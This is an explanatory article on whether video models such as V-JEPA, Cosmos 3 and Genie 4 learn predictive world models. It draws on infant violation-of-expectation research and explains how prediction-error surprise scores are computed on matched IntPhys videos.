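# Do video models learn predictive world models, and how would we tell?

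## What would it mean for a video model to have a world model?

A video model is a neural network trained mainly on video, either to predict missing parts of a clip or to generate new clips. A world model is an internal model that holds a state of the environment and predicts how that state will change, on its own or in response to an action. Developers now routinely call their video models world models, and researchers disagree about whether they should. A network trained on video may learn something like an internal simulator, in which a cup has a position, a speed and a table under it, or it may learn only how cups usually look when they fall. The difference matters most to people who want to use the predictions. If a robot tries out actions in a model before moving, or a company tests a driving system in a simulated street, predictions that look right but are wrong could lead to harm.

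*世界模型* (2026), an overview in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), traces the idea of a world model to 1943, when the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain builds a small-scale model of external reality and uses it to rehearse and reason. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into deep learning with *World Models*, in which they trained a game-playing agent entirely inside a "dream", a simulation that a neural network had learned to generate.

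### State, transition, observation

Cognitive science, control theory and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and reward) each have their own version of a world model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, reduce them all to three parts. The observation o(t) is what reaches the sensors at time t; for a video model, that is a frame. The state s(t) is a set of quantities that sums up the situation and leaves out whatever is irrelevant. The transition, which they call the dynamics, is the rule that turns one state into the next, given an action a(t):

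s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

o(t) = g(s(t))

The function f carries the world forward, and g describes how a state appears to the camera.

The state of a ball rolling along a table can be described by two numbers, its position and speed. A crude rule f adds the speed to the position each second, then subtracts 2 from the speed for friction. If the ball starts 30 cm from the left edge, moving right at 20 cm per second, f predicts that it will be at 50 cm after one second, then at 68, 84, 98 and 110 cm over the next four. If a screen hides the stretch from 60 to 100 cm, the frames show no ball from second 2 to second 4, but f keeps updating the state and predicts that the ball will reappear at second 5. The rule can also take an action as input. If a hand pushes the ball at the start, adding 10 cm per second to its speed, f predicts that it will reappear at second 3.

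The ball behind the screen shows why state and observation differ. A single frame does not contain the ball's speed, and a frame in which the ball is hidden does not contain its position either. A system has to work both out from what came earlier, which Wang and colleagues call state estimation. Older world models for reinforcement learning do this with a running summary that they update at every new frame and action. Most large video models keep no such summary. They use the transformer, the architecture behind language models, in which each piece of the input can draw information from the others, and they work directly on the stored sequence of past frames. Wang and colleagues describe these models' state as, in effect, the entire observation history.

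The early frames of a rolling ball contain its speed, so a network that stores them could recompute the ball's position and speed whenever it needs to. But nothing in the design forces it to, and if the ball stays behind a screen for longer than the stored stretch of video, the information is lost.

People use the term "world model" loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models, which have a transition function that a program can run forward, from implicit ones, which have predictive regularities somewhere in a network's representations but no separate function to call. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrow definition in reinforcement learning (a learned transition function plus a predictor of rewards) and a much broader one elsewhere, which covers any general-purpose simulator that supports causal and counterfactual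 reasoning. In June 2026, the company World Labs proposed classifying world models by whether they output pixels, geometry and physical state, or actions. Under that scheme, a system that only renders pixels can count as a world model, so we can infer very little about a product from the fact that it is called one.

### Three families of video model

A latent representation is the list of numbers into which a network encodes an image or a stretch of video. A *latent predictor* predicts that list for missing or future video, not the pixels. The main example is V-JEPA (video joint-embedding predictive architecture). Bardes, Garrido and colleagues trained it at Meta on about 2 million public videos, without text or human labels (*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, 2024).

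Training starts from a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long. The program cuts it into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and hides about 90% of them. The hidden regions run through the whole length of the clip; otherwise the network could fill many gaps by copying the same spot from a neighbouring frame. An encoder turns the visible blocks into latent representations. A predictor takes these, together with the positions of the hidden blocks, and outputs a list of numbers for each hidden block. Meanwhile a second encoder, the target encoder, processes the complete clip and supplies the lists that the predictor ought to have produced. The training loss is the distance between the two:

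loss = ‖ P(E(x), Δ) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the video, y the hidden part and Δ the positions of the hidden blocks. E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the target encoder. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the difference. "sg" stands for "stop gradient", which means that training adjusts E and P, but not Ē, to lower the loss.

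Without that precaution, the encoder could output the same list for every video and the predictor could predict that list, giving zero loss with nothing learned. So the target encoder's weights are instead set to a running average of the encoder's weights. After each training step, they become α times their old value plus (1 − α) times the encoder's current weights, in the notation of *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). With α close to 1, the target encoder follows changes in the encoder slowly.

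Why this prevents collapse is partly conjecture. Bardes and colleagues argue that the best possible prediction under this loss is the median of the target, given the visible part. The remaining error is the spread around that median, which the encoder can reduce only by extracting more information from the clip. This argument assumes that the predictor stays close to optimal, and they hypothesize that the slow average gives it time to do so. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) describes a method that prevents collapse without the average. It first trains a target encoder to reconstruct pixels, then freezes it and trains a second network to predict its outputs. For the same amount of computation, this gave better accuracy than V-JEPA's successor.

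The argument for predicting representations instead of pixels is that much of a video is unpredictable and unimportant. A network that must reproduce pixels uses capacity on every leaf moving in the wind, while a latent predictor can omit that detail from its targets. Bardes and colleagues tested this by training two networks of the same design on the same videos, one to predict pixels and the other to predict representations, then freezing both and training small classifiers on top. The latent predictor was better at recognising actions in Kinetics-400, where the objects in view often reveal the action (73.7% against 68.6%). The two were nearly tied on Something-Something-v2 (66.2% against 66.0%), which is the relevant comparison for physics because the label depends on the motion itself.

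A latent predictor doesn't generate frames, so nobody can look at its forecast. But if the later frames of a clip are hidden instead of scattered blocks, the training loss measures the error in predicting the future, and surprise scores are based on that error. Meta's current version is V-JEPA 2, which according to *Rethinking JEPA* keeps the original training method with updated settings. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes training on internet-scale video. In October 2026, AMI Labs released a hierarchical version called H-JEPA. The company is chaired by Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA design.

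*Generative video models.* These produce new video from text, an image or earlier frames. Most of them work by diffusion or by its close relative, flow matching, and He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models as World Models*, set out the mathematics of both. In flow matching, a separate network first compresses a training clip into a smaller array of numbers, x₁. The program draws an array z of pure random noise of the same size, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

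x(τ) = τ·x₁ + (1 − τ)·z

The video network receives the mixture, the value of τ and usually a text description. Here τ is the clip's share of the mixture, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean clip, and is unrelated to time within the video. The network learns to output the direction from the noise to the clip, x₁ − z, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and that direction. To generate a clip, one starts from fresh noise and takes repeated small steps in the direction the network outputs until a clean array remains, which a decoder turns back into frames. Diffusion is similar, but noise enters the clip on a fixed schedule and the network typically learns to predict the noise that was added.

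This loss doesn't refer to objects, masses or forces, and the procedure doesn't necessarily run forward in time. In many such models, every part of the clip can influence every other part during denoising, so the last frame forms alongside the first and can affect it. Wang and colleagues count this against them as world models, because a transition function should compute the later state from the earlier one. Autoregressive models generate video in order, one frame or small piece of a frame at a time, each conditioned on what came before. This process is called a rollout, a prediction made in steps that each start from the model's own last output.

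A current example is Cosmos 3, which the chip company NVIDIA released in June 2026 (NVIDIA, *Cosmos 3*, 2026). It writes text one token at a time and, after training with flow matching, produces images, video and sound by removing noise step by step. It compresses video fourfold in time and 32-fold along each side of the picture. NVIDIA initialised the network with the weights of a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text. Whatever Cosmos 3 gets right about physics may therefore come partly from text.

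*Action-conditioned models* also receive an action and predict what follows from it, which supplies the a(t) missing from plain video prediction. Either of the designs above can serve as the base. Cosmos 3 places an action token between each pair of consecutive video pieces. The token is a short list of numbers describing the movement from one piece to the next. For a camera or a car it has nine numbers, three for the change in position and six for the rotation. For a one-armed robot it has a tenth, for how far the gripper is open. In a mode called forward dynamics, the network receives the actions without noise and removes the noise from the video. NVIDIA also trains the same network to infer the actions from clean video and, in a third mode, to generate both together. In that third mode it acts as a policy, the part of a robot that chooses its actions.

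Meta's action-conditioned model, V-JEPA 2-AC, works on latent representations instead. *V-JEPA 2* reports that its training added only 62 hours of robot recordings to the large body of ordinary video. This imbalance is typical because internet footage comes without any record of the forces and commands behind it, and recordings that include them are expensive. In 科技日报, Zhu Jun, founder of the video-model company Shengshu, describes the data as a pyramid, with internet video at the base and robot interaction at the very small tip.

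The best-known interactive system is Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates the view as a user moves through a scene. The 2025 version, Genie 3, generated each frame from up to a minute of earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and that users can change the weather or add objects by typing. For complex events, a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks the request into steps, monitors the frames as they are generated and makes corrections.

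### Four claims under one name

When someone says that one of these systems "has a world model", they may mean any of four things, which run roughly from weak to strong:

1. It tells possible events from impossible ones.
2. It predicts outcomes quantitatively in new cases.
3. It predicts the effects of interventions, that is, of changes made from outside to one part of a system.
4. Its predictions are good enough to plan with.

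A model can tell possible from impossible videos of the rolling ball without being able to predict when the ball should come out from behind the screen. It needs only to rate a video in which the ball reappears as more likely than one in which it vanishes behind the screen. It can do this if it has learned only the rough regularity that things that go behind screens tend to reappear.

Quantitative prediction means predicting specific times and positions, such as the fifth second and the 110 cm mark. A model could correctly judge whether every event is possible and still get every arrival time wrong. Its predictions must also be accurate at speeds, sizes or distances that were not in the training videos, because within the familiar range a network may do well by blending similar clips.

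A model can forecast ordinary footage accurately and still mispredict the effects of an intervention. Suppose balls in the training footage roll fast whenever a hand is visible, because people film themselves throwing them. A network may then link the hand to the speed, which works well on ordinary footage but fails when a hand is merely resting on the table. Oh explains the difference using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung is association, P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has seen x. The second is intervention, P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if one brings x about. The highest is counterfactuals, such as whether the ball would have stopped had nobody touched it. Passive video directly provides information about association. An action-conditioned model also receives actions as input, but if its recordings show only sensible actions by skilled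 operators, it too can mistake what usually accompanies an action for what the action causes.

Planning also requires the model to stay accurate over many steps. A planner runs many candidate action sequences through the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Small errors accumulate over each rollout, and the search tends to favour sequences whose outcomes the model overrates. Yet a model can support planning without meeting every less demanding criterion for a world model. Zidan and colleagues cite MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in several games with a learned model that predicted only the quantities its planning needed. A robot's model might likewise be good enough for moving cups but very poor at predicting how water pours.

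Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others. No agreed test covers all four. The overview in 科技日报 notes that world models lack the standard benchmarks that language models have. It cites a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence survey of 102 public benchmarks in robotics, driving and related fields, which found that the benchmarks were fragmented and that some of their builders also competed on them.

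### Why prediction might produce a world model, and why it might not

The hopeful argument is that video contains too many combinations of objects, speeds and camera angles for a network to memorise. A network that inferred a ball's position and speed could predict all the rolling-ball clips with one short rule, whereas a network without that rule would need a separate pattern for each kind of clip. Training should therefore favour the rule. The video-generator company Runway made this argument early. In *Introducing General World Models* (2023), it wrote that its Gen-2 model had "developed some understanding of physics and motion" in order to generate realistic clips, but still struggled with complex movements. He et al. cite OpenAI's video generator Sora as a sign that the ability to simulate emerges with scale, without anyone programming physical laws into the network. Supporters of latent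 prediction share the premise and add that a network that does not have to draw every leaf has more capacity for what can be predicted.

Doubters reply that training rewards a low average error, which a model can achieve while still making serious physical mistakes. If a ball fails to come out from behind a screen, the error may be only a few hundred wrong pixels in one clip out of thousands, less than the error from a slightly wrong texture on the wall behind it. Training may therefore favour the short rule, but too weakly for the model to learn it. This objection applies most strongly to generative models. It is less clear how far it applies to V-JEPA, whose targets can leave out the wall but could also leave out the ball.

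A separate problem is that the text prompt may give away the outcome. Wang and colleagues point out that if the prompt describes an apple falling from a tree and the apple falls, we can't tell whether the network computed the fall from the scene or followed the prompt. The problem is worse when a language model supervises the generation, as Gemini does with Genie 4, because a sensible order of events may then come from the language model.

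*Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model* (2024) makes a philosophical case against both systems, but it sets a very high bar. Few developers would claim a complete model of the real world, and a system could fall far short of one and still support all four of the narrower claims in some domain.

Errors in the newest systems give doubters some evidence. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' remarks on Google's own demonstration clips. Viewers noticed that a castle tower changes from square to round within about ten seconds, and that a motorcyclist acquires a helmet although the published prompt asked for a rider without one. A conventional game engine could hardly make these mistakes, because it stores the tower's shape and the rider's clothing until something changes them. Google acknowledges that objects and details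 can drift in longer sessions. However, these are chance observations, with no count of how often such errors occur. They also concern only the output, and a network could correctly encode the tower as square but still draw it round. Popular AI concedes that nobody has publicly described Genie 4's internal representations well enough to rule that out.

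## How do psychologists test what infants expect of objects?

Infants can't answer questions and are clumsy with their hands, so their expectations, like a latent predictor's, can't be observed directly. Psychologists instead show an infant a possible event and a matched impossible one and compare the reactions. This is called the violation-of-expectation method, and AI researchers later adapted it to video models. Since the 1980s psychologists have used the method to study intuitive physics, meaning everyday expectations about objects, such as that they persist when hidden and fall when unsupported.

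The older test was whether infants would search for a hidden object. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget covered an attractive toy with a cloth and watched what the infant did. Infants younger than about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that they lacked object permanence, meaning that a toy no longer existed for them once it was out of sight.

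*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) pointed out that this task may underestimate what infants know. To get the toy, an infant has to remove the cloth just so that it can then reach for the toy. Piaget had found that infants begin to chain actions in this way at about nine months, so a younger infant might know where the toy is and still not search for it.

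Another psychologist, T. G. R. Bower, had tried to avoid the problem by watching infants' eyes. He found that two-month-olds looked ahead to where a moving object should come out from behind a screen, but they might only have been continuing an eye movement. He also found that seven-week-olds reacted differently when an object slid gradually out of view than when it dissolved. Infants see objects slide behind other objects every day but never see them dissolve, so they could have been reacting to an unfamiliar sight without any belief about hidden objects. Baillargeon and colleagues wanted a test whose results neither explanation could account for.

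### The rotating screen

Twenty-one infants took part, with an average age of 5 months and 12 days. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to its floor. The screen could swing like a drawbridge through 180°, from lying flat to lying flat on the far side.

The experiment began with habituation, in which an infant sees the same event repeatedly until losing interest. The screen swung back and forth through the full 180° with nothing behind it. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after 120 seconds of looking. Habituation ended when looking time over three consecutive trials was at most half that of the first three, which took about seven trials on average.

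The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two test events, showing each up to three times. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at 120° and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180°, apparently passing through the box, then swung back to reveal the box intact. A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch unnoticed to a second, identical stage with no box in the way. Eleven infants saw the impossible event first and ten saw the possible event first.

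Two observers watched each infant through peepholes and held down a button while the infant looked at the stage. They couldn't see the stage and didn't know the order of the events. The parents wore glasses that blocked their view.

The infants had already seen the full rotation used in the impossible event, but the 120° rotation in the possible event was new to them. Infants who had forgotten the box, or who attended only to the screen's movement, should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event, by a margin that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

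Infants might still just enjoy large rotations, so Baillargeon and colleagues ran a control experiment with 22 other infants, placing the box to one side of the screen so that both rotations were possible. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full rotation first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test with 24 infants aged about four and a half months. For half of them, the box stood in the screen's path. They looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible one, now a 112° rotation, for 17.7 seconds. The other half saw the same rotations with no box at all, because infants in the earlier control might have stared at the box and ignored the screen. They looked for 15.1 seconds at the full rotation and 16.2 seconds at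 the shorter one. The relevant quantity is the difference between the two differences:

(29.2 − 17.7) − (15.1 − 16.2) = 12.6 seconds

The first bracket contains the reaction to the impossible event plus any liking for large rotations, and the second contains only the liking. If the liking is the same with and without a box, the subtraction removes it.

The results for younger infants were less clear. Forty infants aged three and a half to four months showed no effect as a group. After examining the data, Baillargeon divided them by how quickly they had habituated. With the box in place, the nine fast habituators looked at the impossible event for 23.8 seconds and the possible one for 14.7, while the eleven slow ones showed no reliable difference. Such a division can easily produce a pattern by chance, so Baillargeon tested 24 more infants, with a Mr. Potato Head toy as the obstacle, and found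 the same pattern. The evidence for object permanence at this age therefore comes from only about half of the infants tested.

### What infants expect, and when

Psychologists have since designed impossible events to test many other expectations. The table gives approximate ages, most of them from *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), a long review and defence of the method. The entry for inertia comes from *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994).

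| Expectation | Event that violates it | Age at which infants react |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A toy goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap | 2½ months |
| Solidity | An object rolls through an obstacle behind a screen | 2½ months |
| Permanence | A screen swings through the place where a hidden box stands | 3½ months (some infants) |
| Gravity and simple support | A hand releases a box in mid-air and the box stays there | 4½ months |
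| Amount of support | A box stays up with only a small part of its base on a platform | about 6½ months |
| Size and force in collisions | A small cylinder knocks a toy farther than a medium one did | 11 months |
| Inertia | A hidden object fails to keep to a smooth path | not found at 4 or 6 months |

In *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds an object passing behind two separate screens without ever appearing in the gap between them. When the screens were removed, infants looked longer if there was one object than if there were two. This suggests that they had inferred a second object, since a single object would have had to appear in the gap.

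The ages also show that infants develop these expectations piecemeal. At three and a half months, infants react when a tall object disappears completely behind a short screen. But they don't react to a tall object disappearing inside a short container until about seven and a half months, under a short cover until 12 months, or inside a short tube until 14 months. They don't notice that an object's pattern has changed behind a screen until seven and a half months, or that its colour has changed until eleven and a half months. Margoni and colleagues explain these failures by what infants include in their representation of an event. On their account, an infant who hasn't registered a container's height can't be surprised by what fits inside it. Success with one kind of event is weak evidence of success with another, even when an adult would apply the same principle to both.

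Infants can also react to events that are physically possible. At seven and a half months, they expect a box to fall if less than half of its base is supported, so they look longer at a box that balances on a narrow block under its middle. The method therefore tests whether an event fits the infant's own rules, which may be wrong. It doesn't show where those rules come from, and psychologists still disagree about whether infants are born with the basic ones or learn them.

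### Does longer looking mean surprise?

Most critics accept that infants look longer at many of these events, but doubt that they do so because the events violate their expectations. Some, including Bogartz, Cashon and Cohen, suspect that infants are showing a preference for the familiar. Infants often keep looking at something until they have fully taken it in, then turn to something new. In one experiment, three-and-a-half-month-olds preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30. In the screen experiment, the impossible event repeats the familiar 180° rotation, so infants who hadn't fully taken in that rotation would look longer at it for a reason unrelated to the box.

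Rivera and colleagues proposed instead that infants prefer more motion, and the impossible event contains more of it. Sirois and Jackson tested both ideas in 2012 with 10-month-olds, habituating some to the full rotation and others to the shorter one. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (Pätzold and Liszkowski, 2020) reports that Sirois and Jackson reproduced the original result but also found that infants generally looked longer at full rotations and at displays with a box. Together, these preferences would make the impossible event, which has both, the most attractive display even to infants who did not grasp that it was impossible.

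This is a serious problem for the screen experiment, but the earlier controls partly address it. Baillargeon's infants did not prefer the full rotation when there was no box. They were also less than half as old as the infants Sirois and Jackson tested, so both findings could be right.

Margoni and colleagues reply further to the familiarity objection. If unfinished processing made infants look longer at the full rotation, the slow habituators should have shown the effect most strongly, but they didn't show it at all. Some experiments also have no habituation phase. In the test with the box released in mid-air, four-and-a-half-month-olds saw only the test events, so neither event was more familiar. When the hand kept hold of the box in that study's control, the difference in looking time disappeared.

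A sandbox experiment tested whether infants merely learn the pattern they have just seen. Newcombe and colleagues repeatedly showed five-month-olds an object being buried in one place and dug up in another. When they then sometimes broke the pattern by digging it up where they had buried it, the infants showed no particular reaction. Infants who had first seen the object come up where it was buried did look longer when it came up elsewhere. Infants who were only tracking the recent pattern should have reacted in both cases.

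Other objections concern what infants take in. In one test, five-and-a-half-month-olds watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. They looked longer when a tall rabbit failed to appear in the window than when a short one did, which seemed to show that they expected the tall rabbit to be visible. Bogartz and colleagues suggested that the infants followed only the rabbit's face and the strip of screen at the same height, which included the window, a new feature, only when the rabbit was tall. Margoni and colleagues find this implausible, since it requires infants never to glance up at a large window while the rabbit is out of sight. They also point out that the effect vanished if infants had first seen two tall rabbits standing on either side of a screen. Seeing two rabbits doesn't change the strip at face height, but it does offer the explanation that one rabbit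 went behind the screen and another came out.

The same result counts against Haith's argument that infants may feel only a vague unease at odd events, since a hint about a second rabbit shouldn't remove that unease. Similarly, six-month-olds reacted when a box vanished from behind one of two adjacent screens, but not if they had earlier seen the box move by itself. A box that can move by itself could have slipped behind the other screen.

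A different worry is that the effect may be noise from small samples. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, covering both objects and people's actions. They defined two effects:

violation of expectation = looking time (unexpected event) − looking time (expected event)

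perceptual novelty = looking time (expected event) − looking time (last habituation trial)

The first effect averaged 2.1 seconds and the second 1.7 seconds, or 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations. Both are small but reliably above zero. Different factors influenced the two effects, which suggests that looking at impossible events is not only a reaction to visual novelty. Infants who habituated more strongly showed a larger novelty effect but not a larger violation effect, and the violation effect shrank with age while the novelty effect did not.

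This is good evidence that something other than visual novelty drives part of the looking, but weaker evidence about how large the effect is. One statistical check suggested that small or negative results for violation of expectation were missing from the literature, though another found no sign of this. The average is also far below the 11.5-second gap that Baillargeon found in infants aged four and a half months, but the average uses only the first test trial of each kind.

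Brain scans of adults give similar evidence. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, showed 49 adults videos modelled on infant experiments. Early visual areas, which respond to features such as motion and orientation, did not distinguish expected from unexpected events. Areas involved in directing attention did, and one area responded more to unexpected events only when the events were physical. So for adults, the expected and unexpected events differ in more than how they excite the visual system, though an infant's brain may process them differently.

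The defence is weakest on negative results. Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why infants who have an expectation might still fail the test: the events move too fast, there are too few or too many introductory trials, or the infant is tired or anxious. Each reason is plausible, and experimenters have confirmed some of them by changing the procedure. But each addition to the list makes it harder to count any failure as evidence that infants lack an expectation. In a handful of experiments, infants have even looked longer at the expected event, and Margoni and colleagues offer tentative explanations for those results too.

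Psychologists still disagree about the method. Paulus (2022) argues that it rests on too many questionable assumptions and that the field should abandon it, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. Even Margoni and colleagues treat it as a yes-or-no test. A gap in looking time twice as large does not mean that the event was twice as surprising.

### Pupils, glances and toys

Pupils widen with mental effort as well as with changes in light. Pätzold and Liszkowski used this in a test where the final picture is the same in both conditions. A toy moves into an open doorway and either stops there or continues out of sight. The door closes for two seconds, then opens on an empty space. The pupils of 19 infants aged 18 months were wider when the toy should have been there, but those of 28 infants aged 10 months showed no difference. The researchers suggest that younger infants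 don't automatically keep track of hidden objects, and may do so only when the object matters to them, such as when they are about to reach for it.

This fits poorly with the looking-time results at three and a half months, but the difference between the ages is uncertain. It was not statistically significant when Pätzold and Liszkowski compared the two groups directly (p = 0.07). Unlike infants in most looking-time studies, theirs also had no chance to get used to the scene beforehand. Even the 18-month-olds showed no reaction when a toy appeared in a doorway that should have been empty.

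Infants may also turn to a parent when something puzzles them. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, habituated 20 six-month-olds to a hand placing a toy behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal the toy. Half the infants then saw the hand place a different toy, and that toy was behind the screen when it dropped. The other half saw the hand place the usual toy, but the different one was there when the screen dropped. Looking time rose in both groups with no significant difference between them, so it did not distinguish novelty from impossibility. Looks towards the parent rose reliably only after the impossible switch, from an average of 0.4 per trial to 1.9. Each group had only ten infants, so the result needs repeating.

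These measures are all taken after the outcome, so they don't show that an infant predicted it. The infant may only have compared the finished event with what it knows. Eye-tracking can detect predictions in advance, and *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (Daum, Attig and colleagues, 2012) cites studies in which four-month-olds looked ahead to where a briefly hidden object would reappear. The paper's own experiment tested expectations about goals, not physics. Nine-month-olds watched an animated fish swim behind a disc and out to one of two toys. After the toys had swapped places, infants looked longer when the fish went to the other toy, as if they had expected it to go to the same toy as before. But they had not looked ahead to that toy's new position. The two measures agreed only in children over three.

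Margoni and colleagues reply that an infant can predict an event without moving its eyes to where it will happen. That is true, but then we can't tell from looking time alone whether infants forecast events or only judge them afterwards. Recognising that an outcome is wrong may be much easier than working out the right one.

The best evidence that infants register how an event violated their expectations is their behavior afterward. In a 2015 experiment, Stahl and Feigenson showed 11-month-olds an object that seemed to pass through an obstacle or to stay up without support, and then let them play with it. These infants explored the object for longer than infants who had seen an ordinary event. Those who had seen it pass through the obstacle tended to bang it, and those who had seen it stay up without support tended to drop it. General excitement would not explain this match between action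 and violation. In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) found that the extra exploration disappeared if infants saw that the obstacle had an opening, which explained the event.

### The controls a test needs

The disputes over infant looking have produced a list of controls that apply equally when the subject is a video model:

1. Match the two events in everything except the violation. Ideally, the final picture is identical and only the history differs, as with the toy in the doorway.
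2. Repeat the comparison in a version that keeps the suspicious visual feature but makes both events possible. The screen experiments did this by moving or removing the box. If the difference in reaction remains, the feature probably caused it.
3. Separate impossibility from familiarity, either by giving no prior exposure or by familiarising different subjects with different test movements.
4. Rule out simpler expectations. An infant who reacts to a box in mid-air may only be used to seeing boxes on surfaces. The version in which the hand keeps hold of the box tests this, because the box is in the same unusual place but has support.
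5. Change something that ought to change the expectation, such as adding a second rabbit, and check that the reaction changes too.
6. Vary the order of the events, and keep whoever scores the reactions from knowing which event is on show.
7. Show that the measure works on subjects who certainly have the expectation. Sirois and Jackson found no pupil response to the impossible rotation at 10 months, but they tested no older children, so the measure itself may have failed.
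8. Choose the measure, the exclusions and any subgroups before seeing the data, and report them all. Rubio-Fernández (2019), in *Publication standards in infancy research*, reviewed 15 violation-of-expectation studies of how infants understand false beliefs, found that their experimental settings varied widely, and called for standard reporting. Without it, readers can't tell whether the experimenters settled on a procedure beforehand or kept the one that worked.

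## How is surprise measured in a video model, and when does the measure mislead?

A video model's surprise score measures how badly a video fits the model's prediction, so "surprise" here means only prediction error. Researchers compute the score for a video of a possible event and a matched video of an impossible one, and count the pair as correct if the impossible video scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. Like the looking times used to measure surprise in infants, the score can also rise for reasons other than the event being impossible.

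### Matched videos

The best-known matched videos come from IntPhys, a benchmark built with a game engine (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018, *IntPhys 2019*). It tests object permanence, constancy of shape and continuity of motion. In a simple permanence scene, a screen rises in front of one or two objects, hides them completely and drops again. Four videos combine the two possible beginnings (one object or two) with the two possible endings (one or two). The number of objects stays the same in the two physically possible videos and changes in the two impossible ones.

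The two possible videos together contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, down to the pixel. The benefit is easy to see if we suppose that a video's surprise score is the sum of a part b for its beginning, a part e for its ending and an extra amount v if the event is impossible:

impossible videos: (b₁ + e₂ + v) + (b₂ + e₁ + v)

possible videos: (b₁ + e₁) + (b₂ + e₂)

difference: 2v

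Any tendency for a model to make larger errors on scenes with two objects cancels out, much as Baillargeon's subtraction removed infants' preference for large rotations. If a study scores pairs rather than whole sets of four, judgments based on that tendency alone will be right for one pair and wrong for the other, giving a score of 50%.

However, in the simplest scenes, a network could do well merely by comparing the picture before the screen with the picture after it, because the two differ only in the impossible videos. Riochet and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use by adding scenes with moving objects. In the most difficult ones, the number of objects changes twice, so the beginning and end match and only the middle has the wrong number.

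IntPhys scores models in two ways. The relative score compares videos only within a set of four. The absolute score pools all the videos and measures how often the model rates a randomly chosen possible video as more plausible than a randomly chosen impossible one. The absolute score is much harder to do well on, because crowded scenes are difficult to predict whether or not anything impossible happens in them. When Riochet and colleagues tested a simple network of their own on objects that appeared or vanished in plain view, its error rate was 7% on the relative score and 37% on the absolute one.

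### Prediction error as surprise

For latent predictors, the usual formula comes from Garrido and colleagues at Meta, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. A window of, say, 16 frames slides along the video. The encoder E receives the first C frames of the window, and the predictor P outputs latent representations for the remaining M frames. The target encoder Ē processes the whole window, and the program keeps only its output for those last M frames. Surprise at time t is the distance between prediction and observation:

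S(t) = ‖ P(E(first C frames)) − Ē(last M frames) ‖₁

This is V-JEPA's training loss with the future hidden in place of scattered blocks. The window moves two frames at a time, so a video yields a whole series of values, which the researchers reduce to one number:

average surprise = mean of S(t) over all window positions

maximum surprise = largest S(t) at any window position

The choice between them matters a lot. On the 60 object-permanence pairs in the public part of IntPhys, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for the impossible videos and 0.56 for the possible ones. Within pairs, the impossible video scored higher by 0.0078 on average, which is only 1.4% of the total. But the difference was consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.0063 from pair to pair. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives

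0.0078 ÷ (0.0063 / √60) ≈ 9.6

so the gap lies more than nine standard errors from zero.

Without the pairing, the same gap is hard to detect. Some scenes are harder to predict than others, so the average surprise of individual videos had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016. The gap of 0.008 is about half of that. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen impossible video would score higher on surprise than a randomly chosen possible one only about 65% of the time.

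The maximum works better for single videos because a violation usually lasts only a moment. Averaging dilutes that moment with every other window in the video, while the maximum picks it out regardless of how difficult the rest of the scene was. With the maximum, the gap between impossible and possible permanence videos grew to about 0.03, roughly one and a half standard deviations.

For comparing the two videos in a pair, average surprise works better than maximum surprise. Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the videos share, and the averages include every window in which they differ. The maximum depends on one window, which may have nothing to do with the violation. For example, an object entering the scene is hard to predict and causes a spike in both videos. To reduce such spikes on IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues computed S(t) with several context lengths and kept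 the smallest value.

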